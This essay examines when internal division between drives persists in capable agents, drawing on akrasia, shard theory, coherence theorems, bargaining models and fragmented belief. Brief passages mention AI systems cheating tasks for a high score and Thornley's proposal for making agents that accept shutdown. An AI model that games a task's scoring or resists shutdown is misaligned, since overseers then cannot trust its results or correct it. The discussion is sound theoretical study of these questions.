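# Conditions under which internal division persists in capable agents

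## What internal division is and how it can end

Akrasia, also called weakness of will, is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what would be better. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), a teacher stays on the couch watching television although she thinks it is time to get up and grade papers. Donald Davidson, whose 1970 paper shaped the modern debate, set three conditions for such an act: the person does it intentionally, she believes that an alternative is open to her, and she judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. The teacher meets all three, because she stays on the couch intentionally, believes she could get up, and still thinks it would be better to grade the papers.

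One can describe the teacher's evening as a conflict between drives. A drive is a part of an agent that pushes its behaviour toward one kind of outcome, and it need not be conscious or a separate being. One of her drives pushes toward finished work and another toward rest, and tonight the drive toward rest controls what she does. Suppose that the drive toward work wins on other evenings, and that there is no fixed amount of rest she will give up to grade a paper. She is then in a state of internal division, which means that drives that push toward different actions each control her behaviour some of the time, with no fixed rate of exchange between them.

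Akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, is an episode, while internal division is a lasting condition. Either can occur without the other. A single lapse may be a fluke in someone who is not divided, and a divided person may never notice that her drives conflict, in which case she never acts against any judgement.

Internal division needs little explanation in a simple animal, which cannot notice what it loses by being divided. It is harder to explain in the teacher because she is a capable agent, one that can plan over long periods, model itself and learn from missed opportunities. On Sunday she can see that a week of watching television guiltily and grading at midnight gave her neither good rest nor good work, and that a timetable would have given her more of both. If the pattern continues anyway, something must be sustaining it.

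### Judgement, drives and subagents

Some philosophers deny that cases like the teacher's ever occur. Socrates held that nobody continues on one course while believing another to be better, and the moral philosopher R. M. Hare argued for this claim. He held that the judgement "I ought to grade" entails a command to oneself, "let me grade", and that sincerely accepting such a command means carrying it out if one can. On this view, the teacher either cannot get up or does not really think she ought to. Some people do fit one of these descriptions, but others fit neither. J. L. Austin described helping himself to two portions of ice cream at a college dinner, perhaps against his principles, and with perfect calm.

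Davidson tried to explain how such cases are possible by distinguishing two judgements. His akratic agent judges that the reasons, taken together, favour one act, but never concludes outright that this act is better. Michael Bratman replied with the example of Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam tells a worried friend, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Sam has drawn the outright conclusion that abstaining is better, but he drinks anyway.

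A description in terms of drives easily explains Sam's case, because it lets the strength of a motive differ from the value that the person puts on its object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a problem with accounts like this. If the motive is far enough out of line with the judgement, Sam starts to look like the victim of an alien force, and his drinking starts to look like compulsion. A person's judgement can also be less sound than the feelings that conflict with it. In Nomy Arpaly's example, Emily firmly believes that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, discounts her growing restlessness, and one day quits on impulse. Her talents did not suit the field, and the feelings she discounted were responses to good reasons to leave. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a person's considered judgement as the whole agent and everything else as interference.

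Theorists often model a drive as a subagent, meaning an agent with its own preferences. This is convenient because it lets them apply bargaining theory to a single mind, but it may not match the mechanism. An observer can describe a neural network with three layers as one agent or as three agents that pass messages to one another, and the training process is identical under both descriptions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes two ways of attributing goals to a system. The behavioural way counts an attribution as justified when it helps to explain and predict what the system does. The mechanistic way assumes that goals correspond to distinct internal states that researchers can measure. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, there is probably no single correct way to count a system's subagents either.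 It is easier to determine whether a system's behaviour wastes opportunities, and the tests below rely on this.

### Three outcomes and two kinds of compromise

A conflict between drives can end in merger, where one consistent set of trade-offs replaces the conflicting drives and governs all choices. The teacher would then treat an hour of rest as worth the same number of graded papers every day. The conflict can also end in capture, where one drive gains control of all behaviour, so that she either works every evening or never works in the evening again. Or the conflict can persist. Formal arguments give some reason to expect merger in capable agents, though AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that they show only some pressure toward coherence and don't guarantee it.

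An agent with several goals need not be divided. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) helps show why by distinguishing two ways a future AI system could end up with more than one goal from training. In a weighted compromise, the agent pursues several goals at once and trades them off at the same rates in every situation. Kokotajlo's example is someone who balances career and family against helping others, gives 10% of their income to charity and spends dozens of hours a year choosing the charities. In an if-else compromise, the agent pursues one goal in some situations and another in the rest, without trading them off. The example is someone who thinks of themselves as an altruist and in practice attends only to their career, but would make a large sacrifice for a child drowning in a nearby pond.

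A divided agent differs from one that weighs two goals against each other in how it behaves when nothing in its situation prompts the second goal. Kokotajlo imagines a company that maximises profit but would turn to disaster relief if a disaster struck around it and people begged for help. If the company were weighing relief against profit, it would already be giving part of its profits to relief elsewhere or preparing for a disaster nearby. It does neither, because relief affects its decisions only when a disaster is happening around it.

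Merger produces a weighted compromise. Lasting division usually takes the form of an if-else compromise, but such a compromise does not by itself prove division, because a unified agent may also follow a conditional rule. For example, a surgeon who ignores her family during an operation and her patients during dinner may have worked out that this serves both best.

Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated how likely if-else and weighted compromises were to feature prominently in a true account of the goals of Agent-3, an imagined AI system able to do the work of a research engineer. Kokotajlo gave 80% to if-else compromises and 40% to weighted ones. One colleague gave 90% to both, and the other gave 80% to both. The figures need not add up to 100% because the categories can overlap. All three called their figures rough guesses, and the guesses concern what training would put into the system,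 not how long it would stay there. In a footnote, Kokotajlo adds that an agent whose goals switch with context could often gain by modifying itself into a weighted compromise. Someone could therefore think if-else goals are likely and still expect them to merge later.

### Where many drives could come from

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, is an account of how an agent comes to have many drives. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, illustrates it with friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates. Credit assignment, the process that picks out what led to a reward, then strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After many such events the person has a "shard", a drive that influences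 decisions only in situations like those in which it formed. A child who has often enjoyed juice acquires another shard, which makes plans that lead to juice more likely when juice is around. No step in this process sets how much juice is worth relative to friends.

The researchers who proposed shard theory caution against picturing shards as full subagents, like a crowd of little people in the head. One of them guessed that even the most advanced shard lacks a private model of the world. Others have doubted this. People in a bad mood recall bad memories more easily, which suggests that different drives may come with partly different pictures of the world. This matters for internal division because drives that draw on the same information should more easily register the same missed opportunity.

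Shard theory is one of several hypotheses about AI systems. In December 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, listed the idea that reward instils a mix of context-dependent patterns in a system, along with two rivals: the system comes to pursue reward itself, or it acquires some nearly arbitrary long-term goal. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that early training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This account has a single character where shard theory has a collection of drives, but one character can still be as divided as the teacher is. Shard theory explains how division begins better than why it would last, since its proponents expect sophisticated learners to develop ways of negotiating between their shards.

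### Three tests of lasting division

Division has lasted, in the sense that needs explaining, when a case passes three tests:

1. The drives recommend different acts in situations that the agent meets.
2. A change that both drives would accept stays unmade.
3. The pattern survives further learning or reflection.

The test of conflict is the easiest to apply but the least informative, because every agent with more than one goal sometimes passes it.

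The test of the missed gain is the most important one. A drive would "accept" a change if the change brings about at least as much of the outcome that the drive pushes toward. Kokotajlo describes someone who volunteers with an activist group, works for a company, and adopts the aims of whichever group they are with. At work, this person overlooks a cheap way for the company to help the cause. Among the activists, they never think of asking for comments on an advertising campaign. Suppose the chance at work would advance the cause by 5 units and set the career back by 1, while the chance among the activists would advance the career by 5 and set the cause back by 1. The person takes neither chance, although taking both would leave the cause and the career each 4 units ahead on its own scale. This calculation doesn't require comparing the two scales.

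This calculation has to leave out the effort of finding the bargain and keeping to it. If that effort counted from the start, any division that persisted because agreement was too hard to reach would fail the test by definition, ruling out one candidate explanation before anyone had examined it. If the bargain would bring no gain even with that effort left out, the agent's conduct may already look just like a settled trade-off, and there is little left to explain.

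Persistence is a matter of degree, because no particular amount of learning or reflection counts as enough to test it. Learning also does not always push toward unity. Kokotajlo lists what can happen when an employee's ideals clash with what the workplace rewards. The employee may quietly drop the ideals, which amounts to capture. They may keep the words but shift the meaning, or come to believe that the lucrative job serves the ideals after all. Or they may learn not to think about the subject, and say sincerely that they prefer to stay out of office politics. In that last case, the ideals remain intact, but learning maintains the division because further experience on the job strengthens the habit of keeping them out of decisions.

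Noise is one of several patterns that resemble division but fail at least one of the tests. Two students with similar values may disagree about a thought experiment in a philosophy class, and either might have answered differently after watching a different film the night before. Kokotajlo suggests that the goals of capable agents may be stable only within a normal range of situations and more or less random outside it. Random answers serve no drive, whereas a divided agent's choices vary with the situation in a regular way, and in each kind of situation the agent works toward a recognisable outcome.

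A change of mind can also look like division. Someone who resolved on Monday to run on Tuesday, but on Tuesday sincerely thinks it better to rest, contradicts only an earlier judgement. The philosopher Richard Holton would still call some such cases weakness of will, because he thinks ordinary speakers use the phrase for giving up a resolution too readily, whatever the person now judges best. Stroud and Svirsky (2025) report in *Notes to Weakness of Will* that he later became less sure of this reading. Later behaviour helps distinguish a change of mind from division, because a changed mind stays changed until something new comes along, whereas control passes back and forth in a divided agent.

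A single goal with many parts is the pattern hardest to distinguish from internal division. Julie picks a week in Paris over a cheaper week in Peoria, and Jimmy picks chocolate mousse over a healthier bowl of cereal. Each acts against one consideration, but only after weighing it with the others and reaching an overall judgment, so neither misses an available gain. An observer who saw only the choice could not know this. Similarly, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that when AI systems cheat to get a high score on a task, the cheating could come from one coherent desire for reward or from a jumble of separate motives. Telling these apart takes observations across several situations, including some in which the suspected motives would lead to different behavior.

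Three conditions might keep a capable agent divided. First, its drives may never meet, because each is active only in situations where the other is not. Second, the coordination cost may exceed what a bargain would bring. Coordination cost is whatever drives must spend or risk to find, agree on and enforce a bargain, including time, attention and possible betrayal. Third, each drive may hold a defended domain, a range of situations or actions in which it can ensure that another drive would lose more than it gained by taking over.

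## Formal arguments that a divided agent will merge its drives

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) gave an early argument in *The Basic AI Drives* that capable agents will not stay divided. He claimed that AI systems able to improve themselves will clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. (By "drives" he meant tendencies that appear in any advanced system unless something counteracts them, not the competing parts of one agent.) His example of a conflict was a chess-playing machine that also has the goal of playing checkers and must decide how to weigh the two. A utility function settles this by fixing how much checkers is worth relative to chess, so it is a weighted compromise between the two goals.

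Omohundro's argument, from a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is about exploitation, which he defines as a system losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without improving their position. Omohundro takes the expected utility theorem to show that an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Competitors and natural selection act only on weaknesses that are currently being exploited. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could remove the rest in advance, and Omohundro expects it to do so if this is "not too expensive". He also remarked that irrationality in a whole often comes from conflict between individually rational parts, so internal division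 would be one of the things to repair.

*Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* objects that the argument assumes a system already rational enough to want to become more rational, and that some learning algorithms may never reach that level. This objection is weaker for agents that are already capable. But the argument also has a gap, because a divided agent need not have circular preferences, and an agent without them may be impossible to exploit.

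### A committee that nobody can exploit

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, described such a case in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example is an agent that prefers a pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to a plain one, and a pizza with both to a pizza with one. It won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent agent would swap back and forth if swapping were free. The agent has incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. No utility function over toppings describes these preferences, yet nobody can take the agent's money by leading it through a cycle of trades.

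A committee whose members each hold a veto behaves this way. One member wants pepperoni regardless of the mushrooms, the other wants mushrooms regardless of the pepperoni, and a change goes through only if it makes neither worse off. Wentworth showed that if an agent chooses among finitely many options and its preferences contain no cycles, some committee of utility maximisers with vetoes would make the same choices. The smallest number of members such a committee can have is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza case.

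Wentworth's favourite real example was a financial market. Traders compete away any chance to extract free money from it, but economists have shown that a market generally has no utility function. Its response to an offer depends on which traders hold the wealth, and the traders will never spontaneously vote to redistribute that wealth. He thought people were probably similar, and that a complete brain scan would more likely reveal several negotiating optimisers than a single one. On this view, a capable agent could stay divided indefinitely without anyone profiting from the division.

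Wentworth later changed his mind because the researcher Nate Soares pointed out that the committee wastes opportunities even though nobody can exploit it. Suppose an outsider offers two deals to a committee of Alice and Bob. In the first, Alice gives up a pepper and Bob receives two mushrooms. In the second, Alice receives three peppers and Bob gives up two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would end up one pepper richer. Soares argued that smart participants who really wanted peppers would find some way to do this.

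Wentworth replied that the pancreas and the thalamus will not start making side deals over the body's energy supply. Soares granted that many existing systems are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding exploitation. His remaining claim is about agents clever enough to see the gain, which are the agents whose division needs explaining.

### The pizza bargain

John Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell worked out the argument in 2023 using an example in which they share a pizza. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. Lorell likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy and neither will give in.

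Suppose that John and David's pizza is mushroom with probability 0.4, pepperoni with probability 0.2 and anchovy with probability 0.4. They then have a 1/2 chance of being offered a trade of mushroom for anchovy, a 1/4 chance of being offered a trade of anchovy for pepperoni, and a 1/4 chance of receiving no offer. They can accept an offer only if they have the topping it would replace. John vetoes any trade of mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes any trade of anchovy for pepperoni, so the probabilities of the three toppings don't change.

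Before any offer arrives, John and David could sign a contract under which David gives up his veto entirely and John tosses a coin to decide whether to give up his. Mushroom then turns into anchovy with probability 0.4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.1, and anchovy turns into pepperoni with probability 0.4 × 1/4 × 1 = 0.1.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility | Probability with vetoes | Probability with contract |
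|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The probability of anchovy, which they disagree about, is unchanged, but a tenth of the probability has moved from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both like better. John's expected utility rises from 1.8 to 1.9 and David's from 2.0 to 2.1.

The contract also removes the division, since a utility function then describes the pair's choices whichever way the coin lands. If John has to give up his veto, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, the pair ranks pepperoni above both mushroom and anchovy but doesn't rank those two against each other, so an observer could treat them as tied.

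The general claim applies to "strongly incomplete" preferences, in which there are three options A, B and C such that the agent prefers B to A but does not rank C against either. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy fit this description. The agent can then adopt a preference for C over A with some probability and a preference for B over C with some probability. Raising the first probability makes C more common, and raising the second makes it less common. Both effects are continuous, so some pair of probabilities leaves C exactly as common as before. The net effect is a shift from A to B, which every drive prefers.

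The other half of the proof shows that preferences without this pattern already amount to a utility function. Suppose X and Y are unranked and the agent prefers Z to X. Z and Y must then be ranked, since otherwise the three options would form the pattern. The agent must prefer Z to Y, because if it preferred Y to Z it would also prefer Y to X, and those two are unranked. Unranked options therefore compare the same way with every other option, so a utility function can assign them the same number. Only preferences that amount to a utility function are stable, because under any others the drives can still gain from a contract.

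Wentworth and Lorell offered this argument as an intuitive sketch. It awkwardly treats the drives as considering only the next trade when they use their vetoes but planning well ahead when they sign the contract. That combination makes sense if something far-sighted, such as a designer, evolution or a training process, sets a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. For an agent that always looks ahead, the argument has to be about the value of holding a topping given possible later trades, and this value changes as time runs out and new information arrives.

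### Fixed weights and shifting weights

A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi describes what the finished merger looks like. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state it for an agent that acts on behalf of two parties. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. If the parties share the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises

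w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utilities and the weights w₁ and w₂ never change. The proof is geometrical. Plot every policy as a point, with one party's expected utility along each axis. Because the agent can choose between policies at random, the points fill a shape without dents. Any point on its outer edge therefore touches a straight line that has the whole shape on one side, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

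In the pizza case, the contract maximises twice John's utility plus David's. By that measure, pepperoni is worth 8, while mushroom and anchovy are worth 5 each. Because the merged agent is indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, it can decide by coin flip whether to trade mushroom for anchovy.

The weights do not determine how the gain is divided. If John gives up his veto with probability q, he gains 0.2 − 0.2q and David gains 0.4q − 0.1. Both gain for any q between 1/4 and 1, and all of these contracts maximise the same weighted sum. John wants a lower q than David does, so they could fail to agree even though many contracts would benefit them both.

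Critch and Russell show that fixed weights fail when the parties have different beliefs. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Given her beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, and Bob expects the same given his, so both prefer it to splitting the cake even though neither cares about the colour.

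No robot with fixed weights can give them this. If it puts more than two thirds of the weight on one person, that person always gets the whole cake, and if the weights are closer to equal, it always cuts the cake in half. At exactly two thirds it is indifferent between those options, which doesn't help either. Multiplying each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the robot sees does work. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets all of it.

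This is relevant to a single mind if its drives hold different beliefs about the world, as some people suspect they do. The drives could still agree on a policy that none of them would want to change in advance. But the policy would not trade their goals off at a constant rate, and from outside it might look like division, with one drive in control on red days and the other on green ones. It could even end close to capture. If Alice and Bob each kept to their own predictions for three cakes and all three were red, Alice's weight would be 729 times Bob's. Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Once Bob has lost and has no cake, he would much rather have the half he could have had, and Critch and Russell note that the contract helps only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after the bets are settled.

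### Incomplete preferences that waste nothing

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a practical reason for wanting incomplete preferences to last. His paper *The Shutdown Problem* proposes training artificial agents to have them, so that the agents are useful but people can still switch them off. The proposal would fail if capable agents inevitably completed their preferences.

In response to the pizza argument, Thornley says the fault is in the veto rule, and that preferences can stay incomplete under a better one, which he calls the Caprice rule. An agent following this rule compares whole sequences of trades by where they end. It rejects a sequence if another available one ends at least as well by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It can pick any of the remaining sequences.

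Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and know that they will be able to trade it for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. Under the veto rule, they refuse the first trade and keep the mushroom pizza. Under the Caprice rule, they cannot keep it, because they could get pepperoni, which both prefer. They accept the anchovy and may then either stop there or go on to pepperoni, since neither pizza is better than the other for both of them. They have wasted nothing, and anchovy and pepperoni are still unranked. But they no longer have the protection of the vetoes, so John ends up worse off than when he started if they stop at anchovy.

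Wentworth objected that agents rarely know in advance which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers that it is enough to treat uncertain prospects as gambles. Suppose there is an even chance that the pepperoni offer will follow, and the agent would accept it with probability p. Accepting anchovy now is then a gamble that yields pepperoni with probability p/2 and anchovy otherwise. The agent can compare this gamble with mushroom as it would any other option. If it doesn't know that pepperoni might be offered, it will miss the chance but have no reason to change its preferences.

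This leaves the question of how such an agent should compare gambles. One critic argued that keeping the mushroom is still a mistake, because the gamble never ends in anything ranked below mushroom and sometimes ends in something ranked above it. Thornley denies that an agent must always prefer gambles of this kind, because the requirement would make its preferences go round in a circle. Take someone who cannot rank a career as an accountant against one as a musician, even if the pay in either changes slightly. The requirement would have them prefer

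- the musician's career to a gamble between a slightly worse-paid musician's career and a slightly better-paid accountant's,
- that gamble to the accountant's career,
- the accountant's career to a gamble between a slightly worse-paid accountant's career and a slightly better-paid musician's,
- and that gamble to the musician's career they began with.

Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two principles that conflict in a similar way. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of better final outcomes. Statewise Maximality permits an agent not to disprefer a gamble that is certain not to end in a dispreferred outcome. Suppose the prizes of two gambles depend on the same coin toss. The first pays a slightly improved accountant's career on heads and a slightly improved musician's career on tails.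 The second pays the ordinary musician's career on heads and the ordinary accountant's career on tails. Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer the first gamble. But the two prizes are unranked whichever way the coin falls, so Statewise Maximality permits the agent not to disprefer the second. When preferences are incomplete and outcomes are uncertain, people can therefore dispute what counts as a missed gain.

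Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops this line of reply more formally. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences cannot force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never passes up a sure gain. Wentworth's 2019 committee is unexploitable but not opportunistic, which was Soares's complaint. Petersen proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent chooses among the plans acceptable to it at the time. Petersen also derives conditions sufficient for an agent with incomplete preferences to avoid actions that foreseeably leave it worse off.

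These replies seem to refute the claim that a capable agent must complete its preferences or waste resources, but they do less to show that incomplete preferences would last. An agent that has turned down one option must avoid later settling for a worse one, so each arbitrary choice narrows its later options, and over a long life it may come to act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley accepts that this could happen, though perhaps only after a very long time. He also concedes that an agent which lacks a preference between two options has no obvious reason to resist acquiring one. The drives of such an agent could therefore merge even though it is under no pressure to merge them.

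### When every part gains from being combined

Whether a merger suits all the drives depends partly on how similar their aims are. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study this by treating an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent gives more probability to the outcomes it favours more, and its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. They chose this measure because standard language model training also maximises the logarithm of a probability. A part gains from joining a larger agent if it expects more utility under the combined distribution than under its own.

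They compare two ways of combining. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, which has the same effect as drawing one part by lot and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂,

where the weights β₁ and β₂ add up to one. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, much as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Under linear pooling, it is impossible for one part to gain without another losing. The same is true of logarithmic pooling between two parts with different aims if there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose a part gives outcome A a probability of x₁ and the pool gives it x. The part's utility changes by

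(x − x₁) × log(x₁ / (1 − x₁)).

A part that leans towards A therefore gains only if the pool leans towards A even more. But the pool's leaning always falls between those of its two members. If both lean the same way, the one that leans further loses, and if they lean opposite ways, both lose.

With three or more outcomes, every part can gain from logarithmic pooling. Suppose one part gives three outcomes probabilities of 8%, 2% and 90%, and another gives them 2%, 8% and 90%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives them about 4.1%, 4.1% and 91.8%. Each part's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because the pool shifts probability from the two outcomes they disagree about to the one they both favour. Linear pooling would leave that outcome at 90% and lower each part's expected utility to −0.417.

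Lee and colleagues also prove that some sets of parts are incompatible, meaning that at least one part loses however the parts are weighted. And an agent can benefit from joining a group while one of its own subagents ends up worse off, much as a person can benefit from a demanding job that frustrates their desire for sleep. These results are about a mathematical model, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the results hold whether or not anyone could find the parts inside a real network.

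The incompatibility result counts against merger only by a demanding standard, which compares joining the group with having complete control. A drive in a divided agent has control only some of the time. In the three-outcome example, two drives that took turns at random would each expect −0.417, so they would gain more from merging than the comparison with complete control suggests. A drive could reasonably accept a merger that fails this test, unless it had a real prospect of taking over the whole agent.

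### What merger requires

The argument for merger requires that the drives can bargain with each other. John and David can, because they draw up their contract together and each knows what the other wants. The drives in an if-else compromise may never be active at the same time, in which case they cannot bargain.

They also need to share beliefs or find a bet that makes up for the difference. David gains from the contract only because the exchange of mushroom for anchovy is likely enough to come up. If he put its probability at 1/5 instead of 1/2, he would expect to lose 0.02 by signing.

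David and John must also be able to commit themselves to the contract. When someone offers pepperoni for the anchovy pizza, David would do better to veto the trade, as he could before, because at most one offer ever comes and he gains nothing later by keeping his word. John is in the same position when the offer is anchovy for mushroom. If each expects the other to break the contract, neither has any reason to sign it.

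The contract must also be worth more than the effort of bargaining. It is worth 0.1 to each of them, and if either one loses more than that in settling the terms and checking that the other keeps to them, he is better off with the vetoes. Omohundro's proviso about expense covers the same possibility.

The final condition is that no drive can do better by holding out. If David had sole control, he would accept every exchange of mushroom for anchovy and refuse to give up any anchovy. He would gain 0.4, four times his gain under the contract. If a failed attempt to take over carried no penalty, he would be right to refuse the contract whenever his chance of success was greater than one in four.

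## Drives that are active only in separate contexts

John and David could write a contract because both of them cared about the pizza at the same time. Context-bound drives, which influence behaviour only when certain features of a situation are present, may never reach such an agreement. If two of them are never active in the same situation, the agent never experiences a conflict that would prompt it to look for a bargain.

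### Two prices for an hour

Suppose an office worker stays late whenever her manager offers $20 for an extra hour. At home, she regularly pays $60 for a service that saves her an hour of housework. If she turned down an hour of overtime and did the housework herself, she would lose $20 and save $60, leaving her with $40 more and the same amount of free time. If she instead turned down an hour and a half of overtime, she would have $30 more and an extra half-hour of free time, so a drive toward money and a drive toward free time would both be better satisfied.

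No single value for an hour accounts for both habits. Selling an hour for $20 makes sense only if it is worth at most $20 to her, and buying one for $60 makes sense only if it is worth at least $60. If she makes both trades once a week for fifty weeks, the inconsistency costs her $2,000 a year.

The two habits can form separately because she gets the benefit of each choice immediately and bears the loss somewhere else. At work, the manager's offer activates the drive toward money. She accepts, and the $20 strengthens the habit of accepting. The hour she sold comes out of an evening at home, where she doesn't connect her tiredness with that offer. At home, a pile of laundry activates the drive toward free time. She pays for the service, and the free hour strengthens the habit of paying, while the $60 leaves an account she isn't looking at.

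More experience of the same kind won't correct this. The missing $40 is the difference between her actual week and one in which she chose differently in both places. She never lives through that other week, so she never feels the $40 as a loss. She might learn something from a bill she could not pay, but a bank balance $40 lower than it could have been looks like any other.

Her two prices diverge because work and home are separate and because she mostly notices the money at work and the time at home. If the feedback in both places reflected all the money and time her choices used, she would learn the same price in each without ever comparing them. The speed of the feedback also matters. If her only reward came at the end of the year and depended on her total savings and free time, the waste from having two prices would reduce it, and learning might slowly bring the prices together.

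The example works only if the two hours are interchangeable. If she hates housework far more than office work, or would lose a promotion by refusing overtime, one consistent set of trade-offs could produce both habits. She would then gain nothing by changing them, and the case would not count as internal division.

The employee in Kokotajlo's example, who misses easy chances for their company and their activist group to help each other, makes a simpler oversight than the office worker, who has to compare prices from two different places. The employee may have all the relevant facts, but the drive that would make those facts interesting is not active in that setting. Kokotajlo describes this person as prone to groupthink and social pressure, so the people around them cue which drive is active. Better information about either group would not help much, because the employee already knows enough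 to see both opportunities.

### Minds with more than one map

The philosopher David Lewis described a similar separation between his own beliefs in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so these beliefs could not all be true. But he never believed the contradiction as a whole, because his beliefs formed overlapping fragments that were active in different situations. The belief about the street belonged to one fragment, the belief about the railway to another, and the belief that they were parallel to both. He avoided trouble by never reasoning from a mixture of fragments.

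In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), Donald Davidson argued that irrational action requires a mind with parts, because in such cases one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. The teacher's wish to rest is a reason to stay on the couch, but it also makes her abandon the principle that she should do what she judges best, even though it is no reason to abandon that principle. Davidson's parts affect each other during the conflict, whereas Lewis's disagreeing fragments aren't active together, so Lewis's account is the better model for context-bound drives.

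Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, borrows a comparison with an atlas. A person with a single consistent set of beliefs uses one map for everything, while a fragmented person uses different maps in different situations. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, represent such a person with an "access table", which lists the information available to the person in each situation. In one of their examples, a witness confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless face. Calling her confused is not enough to predict what she does, because a second witness with the opposite habits would be equally confused. The table distinguishes them by listing which face guides which task.

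Elga and Rayo's rule for rational choice uses only the row of the table that applies to the person's current situation. The person should do whatever has the highest expected utility according to the information available in that situation. Someone can follow this rule perfectly in every situation and still be inconsistent across them. Similarly, the office worker can respond sensibly to her situation at work and at home and still lose $40 a week.

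Egan, and Elga and Rayo, point out that this kind of model can fit anything if the theorist may divide situations as finely as they like. If every choice gets its own fragment, the model only lists what the person did. Elga and Rayo want the situations to be fine enough to capture the person's behaviour but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description, and they take no position on the mechanism. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) instead ties fragments to how the mind stores information. The same caution applies to drives. The proposed drives should also predict what the person will do in situations the observer has not yet seen. Inventing a new drive whenever the price someone puts on an hour changes does not show that the person is divided.

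Fragments can stay distinct only if new evidence updates some of them and not others. Egan points out that they would become more and more alike if every piece of evidence updated all of them. In one of his examples, a friend was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power went out, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer instead. The friend had updated the beliefs that guided watching television but not those that guided checking email, and discovered the mistake as soon as the computer wouldn't turn on. The office worker's mistake can last much longer because it never produces such an obvious failure.

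Two fragments often merge when someone asks a question that requires both. Elga and Rayo use a puzzle to show how specific the question may have to be. They ask whether any English word ends in "mt", and many people can't answer immediately, although they know how to spell "dreamt". Similarly, the office worker could state both of her prices if asked, but neither the manager's offer nor the laundry prompts her to ask where she gets the worst deal for an hour.

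In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga develop a decision theory that covers what to think about next. As an agent's attention shifts, more information becomes available, and the agent can weigh the expected value of continuing a line of thought. Rayo and Elga conclude that rationality often requires ordinary agents to think in ways that make their minds more unified, though it doesn't require them to know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

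These accounts concern information, and Egan explicitly sets aside fragmented desires as "a different can of worms", which leaves a significant gap. When Lewis's fragments came together, the facts settled what he should believe, which was that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. But if the office worker compares her $20 and $60 values, she learns only that she is wasting money. Any value between the two would stop the waste, and no fact about the world determines which one she should adopt. Bringing drives into contact therefore allows them to merge but doesn't determine the result.

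Egan argued in *Seeing and believing* (2008) that there can be good reasons for fragmentation besides limited processing power. If someone cannot help forming some beliefs unreliably, keeping those beliefs separate stops the errors from spreading to their other beliefs and limits how much of their behaviour the errors affect. Egan also imagines a student who becomes convinced in a philosophy class that there is no causation. The student may do well to argue from that belief in the seminar room and ignore it when playing billiards.

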